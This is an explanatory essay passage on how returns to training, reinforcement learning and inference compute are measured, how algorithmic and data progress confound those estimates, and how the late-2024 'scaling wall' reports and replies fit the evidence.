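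Users' expectations also affect the apparent gain. According to a 2024 Interconnects article, people assume chatbots have abilities they lack because they sound intelligent. When a larger model acquires those abilities, users notice only that it makes fewer mistakes. Practical value can also grow faster than loss falls. In a Forethought essay, Ord notes that financial returns could rise steeply with small improvements in quality, for instance if models became good enough to replace a large share of human labour.

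### Returns to reinforcement learning

Researchers measure the return to reinforcement learning by starting from one pre-trained model, keeping the recipe fixed and recording how many unseen problems the model solves as training continues. The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). They found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

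R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches under the recipe, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours adds 16 percentage points, as does going from 10,000 to 100,000. The next tenfold increase adds only 3. The forecast curve already includes this fall in returns, so a developer who observes it has learned only that the forecast was right.

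In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. This is encouraging, but the forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a 10,000-fold increase.

They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of one recipe differed by only about 2 points. Some recipes that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. A developer whose gains have stopped may therefore have reached the limit of its recipe rather than of reinforcement learning.

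The measured return also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on mathematics problems. Afterwards the models usually solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics, because training had made some useful strategies rarer. On a task called BoxNet, which the untrained Qwen model could rarely solve, training raised the share solved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. How reliably curves fitted early in training predicted later results depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

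Developers' own charts are less informative. Meta and Microsoft AI both report log-linear gains, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. That is also compatible with an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight in the middle. Meta's chart measures training in steps instead of FLOP. If the model's answers get longer during training, each step takes more compute, and the chart overstates the return to compute.

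Ord drew a pessimistic conclusion from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that each axis covered about two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. By this measure, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so using it to raise the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 fitted this estimate.

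Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Other researchers had estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute, the size of one jump between GPT generations, takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching the same jump would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

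Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on unlabelled charts, and that the slope depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would become 100 and his factor of a million would become 1,000. Ord's figures therefore describe OpenAI's recipes of 2024 and early 2025 more than reinforcement learning in general, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so they don't show that OpenAI achieved such an improvement.

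### Returns to inference compute

Measuring the return to inference compute requires no new training. A researcher takes one finished model, lets it use more and more tokens on the same problems, and plots its score against the logarithm of the token count. The plot is often close to a straight line until the score nears its maximum. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force search produces a similar line, so such a line doesn't show that the model uses its tokens well.

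It is harder to tell how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from its training and how much from its longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Sonnet, which Ord assumed was the model it started from. Ord estimated what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it used no more tokens than the earlier model, then credited the improvement under that limit to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to inference compute.

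| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (percentage points) | Gain from more tokens (percentage points) | Share due to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares, like the split between inputs and returns, depend on the order of the two steps. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens. If the earlier model had received the extra tokens without the training, it would probably have gained little, and nearly all of the improvement would count as a return to reinforcement learning. Ord's figures are therefore a good guide to what users must pay for each answer, but not to what would have happened without the training.

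Rising token use also doesn't prove that progress comes from using more inference compute on the same tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks take people more work too. If one model spends $1 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $4 on a four-hour task, inference spending has quadrupled, but each hour of human work still costs $1 to replace. The return to inference compute has fallen only if the successor needs more compute for a task of the same size. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at about the same fraction of human cost, though it illustrates the argument with invented data.

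Comparing different models mixes the effect of better methods into the measurement. Epoch AI found that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds. Treating the two results as points on one curve would wrongly suggest that using fewer tokens doesn't lower a model's score.

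### Why a combined return misleads

Adding pre-training and reinforcement learning compute into one total can make returns appear to collapse even when the return to each is unchanged. Suppose pre-training compute stays at 100 units while reinforcement learning compute starts at 1 unit, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 4 points to a capability index.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in total (OOM) | Points gained | Points per OOM of total |
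|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 110 | 0.04 | 4 | 108 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.26 | 4 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.74 | 4 | 5 |

The apparent return falls by a factor of 20, although reinforcement learning is as productive in the last row as in the second. Ord uses this to explain why the early gains from reasoning models seemed to need almost no extra compute. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 may have raised total training compute by only about a tenth. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which corresponds to the third row. Beyond that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The slowdown that follows is real for a developer paying for the compute, but it happens because reinforcement learning is no longer a small share of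 the total, not because it has become less productive.

Inference compute should not be added to training compute. A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time someone uses it, so the sum would depend on how much customers use the model. But ignoring inference compute also distorts the measured return to training. If a developer runs an existing model ten times longer on each problem, its score may rise with no additional training compute, which makes the return to training appear infinite.

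Meta avoids some of this confusion by tracking pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference separately. But the return to each input depends on the other two. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model surpassed a smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Part of the return to pre-training therefore appears only after reinforcement learning, and a developer that evaluated the larger model before that stage would underestimate the benefit of its size.

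To capture these interactions, a developer could pre-train models of three sizes with one recipe, test each after three amounts of reinforcement learning, and run every version with three token limits. The 27 scores would show how much a tenfold increase in each kind of compute adds at every level of the other two. The developer would need only three pre-training runs and three reinforcement learning runs, because it can save copies of each model partway through reinforcement learning and change the token limit without retraining.

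## Separating compute from algorithmic progress

Outsiders rarely see two models that differ only in compute. When a developer trains a bigger model, it has usually also changed the architecture, the data and the training procedure, so benchmark scores reflect the combined effect. To isolate the effect of the extra compute, an outsider has to estimate how much the better methods contributed and subtract that.

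The estimated return to effective compute depends heavily on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. The invented index from earlier rises 14.4 points a year while training compute grows by 0.7 OOM. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year and the return is 12 points per OOM. If they cut it to a tenth, the return is 8.5 points per OOM. Researchers have published both rates and several others.

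### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute in successive years, and measure how fast that minimum fell. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early example, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, eventually fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months on average.

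The result depends on the performance level chosen. If the level is easy to reach, old methods need only a modest increase in compute, and algorithms seem to matter little. If it is so hard that old methods would need an enormous amount of compute, almost all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Few models perform at any given level, so a single pair can distort the estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. In a 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI points out that this pair alone would imply that the compute required falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

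*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, fits a trend line to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including gains from post-training. Many of the later models reason at length before they answer, so some of that saving comes from using more inference compute.

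The other method is to fit a formula that contains both compute and calendar time. In its simplest form,

index = constant + r × log₁₀(C) + s × t

where C is training compute, t is the year, r is the return to compute, and s is the number of points that models gain each year at the same compute. Dividing s by r gives algorithmic progress in OOM a year. If models gain 6 points a year at fixed compute, and a tenfold increase in compute is worth 12 points, then a year of better methods is worth half a tenfold increase.

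*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token count for more every year. The compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every 8 months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. Older accounts often quote a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, from the paper's first version.

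*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) updated the estimate with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, combined into a single scale by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. The estimates in Epoch AI's review range from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. The review's best guess, counting all training compute, is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

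The last column of this table shows what each estimate would imply about the invented index.

| Source | Yearly saving | Range | Implied return (points per OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 12.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | About 6 times | 1 to 50 | 9.7 |
| Epoch AI | About 10 times | 2 to 50 | 8.5 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | – | 7.6 to 5.8 |

The figures cover different periods and kinds of training, so they don't all contradict each other. The study of 2012 to 2023 excluded post-training, and progress may have sped up since. The review's author thinks the evidence supports "several times a year" better than any particular number, because different methods agree on that much. A simple comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 also fits this estimate. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute,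 which suggests that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that models achieve at each level of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the estimates from earlier models still fit later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, however, the best score at a given level of compute kept rising. A single rate of algorithmic progress for all capabilities may therefore average rapid gains in some with very small gains in others.

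An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters much less when comparing two periods, provided the true rate stays the same. In the first phase of the earlier chip shortage, compute growth halved to 0.35 OOM a year while methods still added 0.5. The index slowed from 14.4 points a year to 10.2, but the return stayed at 12 points per OOM. An analyst who assumes methods add 1 OOM a year calculates a return of 8.5 before the slowdown and 7.6 after it. Both figures are far too low, but the apparent fall is only 11%. The diagnosis goes badly wrong when algorithmic progress changes at the same time as compute growth and the analyst can't tell.

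### Compute and time rise together

A regression can separate r from s only if compute and time vary independently, and they hardly do. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a model's release year is a good guide to its compute. If every model lay exactly on that trend, all three rows of this table would fit the invented index perfectly.

| Return (points per OOM) | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Implied yearly saving |
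|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 times |
| 6 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 50 times |

Real models scatter around the trend, which helps a little. But if the correlation between the logarithm of compute and the year is 0.95, the margin of error on each effect is about three times as wide as it would be with no correlation, and at 0.99 it is seven times as wide.

Ho and colleagues list as a limitation that they could not tell from their data whether better algorithms make each unit of compute count for more or steepen the scaling curve. They compared about 90 versions of their formula, including some in which the curve steepens, and several of these fitted almost as well as the version they chose.

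The most informative models are those trained with an unusual amount of compute for their year, such as a small model that uses the latest methods. These models are scarce. According to one contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *revisiting algorithmic progress*, techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones on small models, so few researchers try to make them work there.

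Another approach is to estimate the return to compute separately. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Ho, Denain and colleagues did this with three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by one recipe. Because the recipe is the same within a family, the slope of capability against compute should not reflect algorithmic progress. They averaged the three slopes, used the average to subtract the effect of compute from every model's score, and attributed the rest to better methods.

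This avoids the regression problem, but the estimate now depends on three slopes that differ. The first two families imply savings of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20 times. Its slope is flatter, so compute accounts for less of the improvement and algorithms must account for more. The researchers couldn't explain the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but they had no strong grounds for excluding it. Their central estimate of 6 times a year is a compromise between figures that would lead to very different conclusions about returns.

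A slowdown in compute growth breaks the link between compute and time. This makes it possible to estimate the return to compute if that return and the yearly gain from methods are the same before and during the slowdown. In the chip shortage, the index's growth slowed by 4.2 points a year when compute growth fell by 0.35 OOM a year, and dividing 4.2 by 0.35 gives the correct return of 12 points per OOM. Because the method assumes a constant return, it can't be used to test whether returns have fallen.

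### Developers choose their compute

Another drawback of models with unusual amounts of compute is that their developers had reasons for choosing those amounts. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because new post-training methods offered a cheaper improvement. A regression that includes both models but doesn't control for their methods would underestimate the return to compute, because the model with less compute performed better.

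Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out the consequences. The formula used by Ho and colleagues gives every developer the same quality of methods in the same year, so in 2025 Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory would all be equally good. In reality each developer is ahead of or behind the average. Whitfill simplifies the formula to one input, data, and adds this difference as a term ε:

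ln L = constant − β × ln D − s × t − β × ε

L is the prediction error, D is the amount of data, β is the return to data, and s is now the yearly fall in the logarithm of the error. Nobody observes ε, so a regression leaves it out. If ε is unrelated to D, the omission only adds noise. But if the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the estimate of β includes the effect of those methods and is too high. The estimate of s/β, the rate of algorithmic progress, is then too low. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

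The bias can go either way. A company with excellent engineers may be good at both gathering data and using it. But a company with better methods may beat its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for a larger one. Good methods then go with less data, so the estimated return to data is too low and algorithmic progress looks faster than it is.

Whitfill's evidence for the second case is the gap between two estimates of β. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, including the reanalysis of the Chinchilla runs by Besiroglu and colleagues, but about 0.04 in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Since algorithmic progress is s divided by β, using a β that is nine times too small would overstate progress about ninefold. Correcting for this would lengthen the headline halving time for compute from 8 months to six years.

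That correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. Ho and colleagues also left the floor out of their formula. When a formula includes a floor, the exponent describes only the error above it. According to the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, a very large model trained on 100 billion tokens is already so close to the floor that 1% more data lowers its total error by only about 0.036%. Even with no selection bias, a formula without a floor would therefore give an exponent near 0.04 for such a model, and about 0.13 for a model trained on 1 billion tokens. Most models in the dataset are smaller, so the missing floor may not explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain much of it. Ho and colleagues also report that including a floor barely changed their estimate of algorithmic progress.

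Whitfill's simulation shows that even moderate selection could distort the estimate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study but made up the models' errors so that the true rate of progress is 45% a year. The regression estimates 16.5% when the correlation between methods and the amount of data is 0.5, and 93% when it is −0.5. These estimates depend on how much developers differ from one another, which Whitfill had to assume.

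A change in which developers train the largest models could look like a fall in returns to compute. During the years of rapid scaling, the developers with the best methods often trained the largest models. By 2025 most of the best models were fairly small, and some much larger ones did not clearly beat them. If the correlation between model size and the quality of methods went from positive to negative, a regression on the earlier models would overestimate the return to compute, and one on the later models would underestimate it. An analyst who compared the two would find falling returns and faster algorithmic progress, even if neither had changed.

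### Methods that save more at larger scale

All the estimates so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to reconstruct the savings from individual innovations. The yearly rate Ho and colleagues found compounds to about a 22,000-fold saving over roughly a decade. If a steady stream of inventions produced that saving, undoing them should make a model thousands of times less efficient.

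Gundlach and colleagues replaced modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter model with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The effects were small. A newer activation function raised training efficiency by 17%, a better way of encoding word positions raised it by 44%, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the change of architecture, predicted that the complete modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the old one, but a direct comparison found it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Replacing one of several components designed to work together also makes the others less effective, so testing each one separately exaggerates its contribution.

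They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM, which reads text one token after another, was the standard architecture for language before 2017. The fitted exponent on the part of the loss above the floor was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, early and modern versions of the Transformer had nearly the same exponent.

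Extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the curves imply that the switch to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The other scale-dependent innovation, the Chinchilla method of dividing compute between model size and data, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Everything else included in the estimate contributed a factor of 2.6, and the three factors multiply to about 3,360. The two innovations' 88% share is a share of the logarithm of that total.

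The long extrapolation makes the total unreliable. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Varying the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The finding that two innovations account for most of the total is more robust, because it held throughout these variations. The experiments don't cover better data, reinforcement learning, or methods developed after 2023.

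The gains from other methods may grow with scale too. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate 7-fold and 20-fold savings in large runs, with the savings growing as compute increases. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to work better in larger models, but acknowledges that nobody has measured this cleanly.

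Scale dependence can make a single invention look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then only enlarge their models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the usual method shows tenfold algorithmic progress over those years, even though no algorithm improved after the switch. Using figures from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew. At a constant 1e18 FLOP, it would have doubled only about every 13 months.

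Slower growth in compute can therefore show up as slower algorithmic progress. The two exponents imply that each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute raises its advantage over an LSTM by 0.4 OOM. If the same is true of the methods behind the invented index, and compute grows 0.7 OOM a year, existing methods gain 0.28 OOM a year from scale alone, and new ideas contribute the other 0.22 of the usual 0.5.

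If compute growth halves to 0.35 OOM, the gain from scale falls to 0.14. New ideas still contribute 0.22, so effective compute grows by 0.71 OOM and the index by 8.5 points. An analyst who assumes that algorithms still contribute 0.5 would calculate a return of 10 instead of 12 and report that returns had fallen by a sixth. Another analyst, who knows the return is 12, would find that algorithmic progress had dropped from 0.5 OOM to 0.36 and might conclude that researchers were running out of ideas. Both would be wrong, because only compute growth changed. This drop in algorithmic progress starts with the first model that is smaller than the trend, unlike the slowdown that follows when researchers have less compute for experiments.

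The split between compute and algorithms also depends on which architecture is the baseline. In this example, methods improve by 0.5 OOM a year when measured against the old architecture. When they are measured against the current one, the gain from scale is credited to compute. Compute is then worth 16.8 points per OOM, and algorithms improve by only about 0.16 OOM a year. Both descriptions fit the same history and predict the same 8.5 points after the slowdown, but combining the return to compute from one with the algorithmic progress from the other gives a wrong forecast. In a real case reported by Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and 0% when measured against ordinary Transformers.

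A lasting shortage of compute may not slow algorithmic progress as much as the past pattern suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With compute fixed, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale is hard to recognise in small experiments, so a shortage could prevent researchers from discovering it.

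### How much of the progress is better data

Neither small refinements nor scale dependence easily explains the fastest estimates. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's reviewer finds that hard to believe, because the two models use fairly similar algorithms. The reviewer attributes much of the difference to better data, which would also help explain why capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute seems to have grown little.

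In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used a controlled experiment to compare the gains from better data with those from better training recipes. They took one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of 1.57 per year, about half the rate found by Ho and colleagues.

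Patel and Han chose the combinations themselves, so selection bias can't explain their result, but scale might. They suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text, and that many recipe improvements matter because they keep very large runs stable. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps less as compute grows and that a large enough run does best with no filtering. If so, some data improvements lose value with scale, unlike the Transformer, whose advantage grows, and part of the measured algorithmic progress would disappear as models grew. An analyst might mistake that for a fall in the return to compute.

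Some of the apparent progress from data comes from smaller models learning from larger ones whose compute isn't counted. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the larger model's training compute, a reduction of more than 30 times if the larger model's compute is left out. *A Rosetta Stone* excludes models known to have learned this way, though outsiders can't always identify them.

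Software that uses chips more efficiently can cause a similar error. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a company that restores its utilisation from 40% to 60% might count this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms. But an estimate of training compute based on chips, time and utilisation already includes the improvement, so adding it to algorithmic progress counts it twice and makes the return look too low.

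*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* also reports signs that algorithms themselves contributed more in 2025 than from 2022 to 2024, as developers got reinforcement learning to work and adopted new architectures and optimisers. Better data probably contributed to the gains from reinforcement learning too, because it works only when the starting model can already solve some of the problems.

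### What would break the tie

A controlled experiment at several scales would deal with all three problems. A developer could train an old recipe and a new one with four or five amounts of compute each. Because the developer sets the compute, it would not vary with the date or the quality of the methods. If the new recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, its gains will remain when compute slows down, but if the saving grows with scale, some of them will be lost. Swapping the datasets between the recipes would separate the effect of data from that of algorithms, as in the experiment by Patel and Han.

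Training models with both old and new recipes becomes expensive at large scale. At 40% utilisation, a run of 1e22 FLOP takes about 7,000 hours on one H100 chip, or seven hours on a thousand. A well-funded research group could afford several such runs, which would replace most of Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation with measurements. At 1e25 FLOP, each run would take 7 million chip-hours, and only a few companies could pay for a whole series. The old recipes would also need careful tuning at every size, since a badly tuned baseline makes the new recipe look better than it is.

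Without an experiment, outsiders could look for changes in compute that are unrelated to the quality of a developer's methods. Whitfill suggests this approach, which economists call using an instrument. Suppose two developers have been improving at the same rate, and a fire at a power station delays one company's new data centre. That company trains its next model with half the compute it had planned, a loss of 0.3 OOM, and the model scores 3.6 points lower than its rival's. The return is then 12 points per OOM, calculated without estimating algorithmic progress.

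The shock would have to reduce the compute for the final run without changing the method. A delay of a few months, after the developer has finished its experiments, comes close. Export controls that last for years are less suitable, because they also reduce experimental compute and give developers a reason to look for more efficient methods. One case would not be enough, because two models can differ by a few points for many other reasons. Outsiders would also need reliable figures for the compute each developer planned and used. With enough cases from different years, they could estimate the return to compute in each period and see whether it had fallen.

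## The late-2024 dispute over a scaling wall

In November 2024, three news organisations reported that the leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from their largest new models. A public argument followed about whether AI had hit a "wall". Most participants made claims about returns, but nobody outside the companies knew how much compute the disappointing models had used.

### What the press reported

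The technology news site The Information published the first story, about Orion, the model OpenAI was developing to succeed GPT-4. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that Orion would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. According to passages reprinted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, employees who had used or tested Orion found it better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It did better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding.

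*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong 2024, Reuters) described delays and disappointing results at several major laboratories. On November 13, Bloomberg published the most detailed account, which extended the story to Google and Anthropic. NDTV carried the Bloomberg article in full.

| Claim | Who made it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 | Unnamed OpenAI employees | The Information |
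| Orion missed OpenAI's performance target and was a smaller step than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Two unnamed people | Bloomberg |
| Too little coding data was part of the reason | Two unnamed people | Bloomberg |
| Google's next Gemini fell below internal expectations | Three unnamed people | Bloomberg |
| Claude 3.5 Opus improved by less than its size and cost warranted | One unnamed person | Bloomberg |
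| Laboratories trying to beat GPT-4 met delays and disappointing outcomes | Three unnamed people | Hu and Tong |
| Results from scaling up pre-training have plateaued | Ilya Sutskever, in paraphrase | Hu and Tong |

Every report that a particular model had disappointed came from anonymous sources. Several reporters heard similar things about three companies, so the claims were probably not made up. But readers could not tell what the sources had measured or how much improvement they had expected.

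The companies' named representatives disclosed little. A Google DeepMind spokesperson was "pleased with the progress" on Gemini. Anthropic said it had removed mentions of Claude 3.5 Opus from its website as a marketing decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that scaling laws were "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

### What Sutskever told Reuters

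Sutskever was the only named insider the press cited for a plateau. His view carried weight because he had co-founded OpenAI and was one of the best-known advocates of scaling. But "plateaued" was the reporters' word, and the sentences they quoted directly are vaguer. Sutskever called the 2010s "the age of scaling", said that everyone was now looking for the next thing, and added, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

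Some readers concluded that the reporters had misunderstood Sutskever and that he meant only that other directions now worked better. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the hardware behind AI training, said that the printed quotations alone did not support the paraphrase, though it might be fair if Sutskever had said more than the article quoted. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that when a credible outlet writes that someone "told" it something, it is attributing the claim to that person, and that a news story prints only a small part of an interview.

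Lovely is probably right about how journalists work, so Sutskever probably did say something close to the paraphrase, but it is still unclear what he meant. A plateau could mean that larger runs bring no gain at all, that each tenfold increase brings less than the last, or that the gains are no longer worth the money. As Nesov pointed out, Sutskever had left OpenAI before it trained its first model on 100,000 H100 chips. He may not have seen Orion's results. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on an alternative to larger pre-training runs and had far less money than its rivals, so he stood to benefit from the view that the old method was reaching its limits.

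### The case for falling returns

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, took the reports as proof of a long-standing prediction. His best evidence was a remark by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said that companies were adding chips at the same rate as before but "we're not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it". Andreessen's remark is a claim about diminishing returns in the strict sense, because it compares the gain with the input. His firm had also invested heavily in AI developers, so he had no obvious reason to understate their progress.

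But Andreessen was talking about chips in general, and a company can buy many more chips without training a larger model. According to *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), OpenAI had done roughly that, using most of its additional compute for smaller models that were cheap to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

Marcus also argued that all developers were reaching about the same level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* made a similar point with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which had converged since 2023. Open models had caught up with much more expensive ones within 18 months, which seemed unlikely if the richest companies could still improve their models by spending more. But one would also expect convergence if all these companies trained with roughly the same amount of compute, and the test's maximum score limits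 how far apart good models can score.

One of Marcus's earlier criticisms holds up better. In April 2024, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he objected to a popular claim that AI capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The figure came from the study by Ho and colleagues, which measured algorithmic progress, not growth in capability. Developers can keep making GPT-4's abilities cheaper without producing anything much better than GPT-4, and that fairly described the market in the spring of 2024.

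### The replies

Altman answered on November 14 with "There is no wall." Platformer noted that he seemed to be denying the implications of the reports more than any particular claim in them. The slogan is hard to assess because it would be true even if the return to compute had halved. An OpenAI employee who posts as Adam.GPT had made a fuller case on November 10, in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. He wrote that developers could now scale both training and inference, and that training larger models for longer still worked.

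In December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) at the research firm SemiAnalysis developed the argument about new kinds of scaling in *Scaling Laws*, where they compared the dispute to the end of rising clock speeds in processors. Anyone who measured only clock speed would have thought that progress had stopped in the 2000s, but manufacturers had turned to chips with several cores. Similarly, AI developers were now putting compute into reinforcement learning, synthetic data and inference. Events soon supported this view. The best score on the FrontierMath problems was 2% when the article appeared on December 11, and on December 20 OpenAI announced o3, which scored 25%.

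Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed in a passage that Willison (2024) posted three days later. He called the wall real only "in a very narrow sense", namely that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. Lovely, who had predicted in June that the next generation would disappoint, changed his mind too. He gave the new reasoning models as his main reason in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*

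These were good grounds for expecting AI to keep improving, but they are weak evidence about the return to pre-training, because a new input can speed up progress whatever happens to the return on the old one. Clark's "narrow sense" was close to the sceptics' technical claim, and a senior figure at a leading laboratory had just conceded it, at least for benchmark scores. But Clark did not say how much extra compute went into each gain, so even the concession doesn't show that returns had fallen.

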